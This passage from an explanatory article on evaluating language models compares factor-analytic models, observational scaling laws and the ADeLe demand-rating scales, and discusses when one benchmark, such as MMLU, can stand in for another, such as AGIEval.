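where $f$ is a short list of abilities, $L$ contains the loadings, which show how much each test depends on each ability, and $e$ is error specific to each test. Two tests with similar loadings depend on the same abilities. Observational scaling laws come from computer science. They use principal components as the abilities and relate them to model size and to performance on new tasks. Principal components have no separate error term, so a quirk of one test, such as an odd answer format, can end up as part of an ability.

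Kearns combines the two approaches in the structured capabilities model to separate size from ability. It keeps the error term and lets each ability depend on the logarithm of the number of parameters. It also rescales the scores, because accuracy tends to follow an S-shaped curve as models grow.

In the ordinary latent-factor model, one factor explained 72 percent of the variance that the BBH tasks share. In the structured model, the three largest factors explained 41, 36 and 14 percent. Kearns takes this as evidence that the dominant factor was a stand-in for size. But a version with rescaled scores and no information about size gave almost the same split: 41, 37 and 14 percent. So the rescaling, rather than the information about size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Size also explains only part of the agreement between tasks. Their average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48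 when Kearns removed the effect of size.

The structured model predicted the top group of models better than observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 tasks. Its average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the scaling laws, but the difference wasn't statistically significant ($p = 0.64$), and about 70 percent of the difference came from Temporal Sequences. An evaluator could use such a model to see whether two benchmarks have similar loadings, but the results depend on choices like the rescaling, so they are more useful for questioning whether one benchmark can stand in for the other than for confirming that it can.

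Any method based on scores will also miss an ability that all current models have or that all of them lack, as the ADeLe Team describes. Such an ability doesn't explain any differences between the models, so it won't appear as a factor. Two benchmarks can therefore agree almost perfectly even though only one requires, say, keeping track of a very long document. The agreement will weaken when some models learn to do that and others don't.

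#### Rating the questions

ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, avoids this by rating what each question requires, regardless of how models score on it. It has 18 scales, including logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences, and each runs from 0 (not needed) to 5 or more. It also rates models on these scales. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives a simplified example with four abilities. A model with levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its level in the second ability is too low and its strength in the third doesn't help.

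In the version published in *Nature*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and to 15 language models. GPT-4o rated the questions, and its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people, averaging 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right.

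The ratings can explain why tests with the same label give very different results. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5 percent on GSM8K and 13.3 percent on the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. Both are supposed to test mathematical reasoning, but a typical GSM8K question needs quantitative reasoning at level 2, while the OlymMATH problems need about level 4 or 5. GSM8K can't separate two models that both handle level 2 easily, so it would be a poor stand-in for OlymMATH when comparing strong models.

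Zhou and colleagues also checked whether benchmarks measure what their designers intended. They counted a benchmark as sensitive to an ability if its questions had an average demand of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1. They counted it as specific if the average demand for every unrelated ability was below 2. No benchmark did well on both. These are the results for exams:

| Exam | What it is meant to test | What it was sensitive to |
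|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | Applied sciences |
| LSAT (law school admission) | Analytical and logical reasoning, reading | Everyday knowledge, social sciences |
| Civil service examination | Logical reasoning | Applied sciences, social sciences |
| SAT (college admission) | Critical thinking, problem-solving, analysis | How unusual the question is |

The exams are probably better than the table suggests. A test in which nearly every question needs logical reasoning at level 3 would fail the sensitivity rule because its demands vary too little. A broad suite can test legal knowledge but have a low average demand for it. If a seventh of the questions need legal knowledge at level 4 and the others need none, the average is only 0.6. The full distributions of demands are more useful than these pass marks for choosing a representative benchmark. If two benchmarks have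 very different distributions, a high correlation between their scores probably reflects the models' general strength.

The ratings also predict results on individual questions, which an average score can't do. Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor on them and measured how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 50 percent. The predictor scored 84 percent on familiar tasks, 81 percent on new tasks and 75 percent on entirely new benchmarks. This makes ADeLe somewhat useful for finding likely failures, though less so on new benchmarks.

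Among the 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on size, while logical and quantitative reasoning improved clearly in models trained to reason step by step. Two exams that require different mixtures of knowledge and reasoning could therefore agree closely while models differ mainly in size. Their results could agree less once some developers add reasoning training. The current scales may not show such differences among the strongest models, because the collection has few high-quality questions at level 5 or above. The scales also cover only text.

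### Checking new models

Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that their choice of five benchmarks applies to one snapshot of the data and that anyone with newer data should repeat the selection. The same applies to any representative benchmark. Evaluators can check one by running the benchmark it predicts on a random quarter of new models and recording how far each score falls from its prediction. They should choose the models at random because checking only suspicious results will make them overestimate how often the prediction fails.

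For a pair of benchmarks with a typical error of 4.2 points, five such checks can detect an average shift of about 4 points. With a typical error of 10.2 points, the shift would have to be about 9 points. Recording each model's developer and main training method takes little effort, and after a few dozen checks these records allow a rough test of Prentice's criterion.

### Two decisions about MMLU and AGIEval

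Zan and colleagues found that MMLU and AGIEval rank small models similarly. Whether that is enough for an evaluator who already has MMLU scores to skip AGIEval depends on the decision the scores will inform.

Suppose a developer has saved 20 checkpoints while training a small model and wants to pass the best few on for fuller testing. MMLU is probably enough here, because the developer only needs a rough order and the model is similar in size to those in Zan and colleagues' study. The checkpoints also come from the same training run, so predictions of their AGIEval scores from MMLU should be off by a similar amount for each.

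If those errors have a standard deviation of 5.8 points and a correlation of 0.8 between checkpoints, a checkpoint whose predicted AGIEval score is 6 points behind the leader's has only a 5 percent chance of being ahead. The developer can drop any checkpoint further behind than that. The standard deviation and correlation are both assumptions, so it would be sensible to check them by running AGIEval on a few early, middle and late checkpoints. If the developer added exam questions to the training data partway through, later checkpoints might score higher on MMLU for reasons that don't carry over to AGIEval, so AGIEval would be worth running on checkpoints from before and after the change. It would also be worth running if the developer has used MMLU for many rounds of selection, since repeated selection can favour improvements specific to MMLU.

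A customer choosing between two leading models from different developers should not rely on MMLU. Strong models score close together near the top of its range, and we can infer little from Zan and colleagues' small models about how well MMLU and AGIEval agree there. The developers may have trained their models differently, and AGIEval's law and civil service questions may need a different mix of knowledge and reasoning from MMLU's. AGIEval also includes Chinese exams, while MMLU is in English. If errors are independent, as assumed above, a predicted 3-point lead on AGIEval would be wrong 36 percent of the time, and differences between developers could raise that rate.

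A random sample of AGIEval's questions is enough to measure the difference directly. If both models answer about 90 percent of the questions correctly, the difference measured on a sample of 1,000 has a standard error of at most about 1.3 points. A real 3-point lead would then appear reversed only about 1 percent of the time. But if the customer wants the model for drafting contracts, the money would be better spent on having both models draft some, because neither suite tests that.
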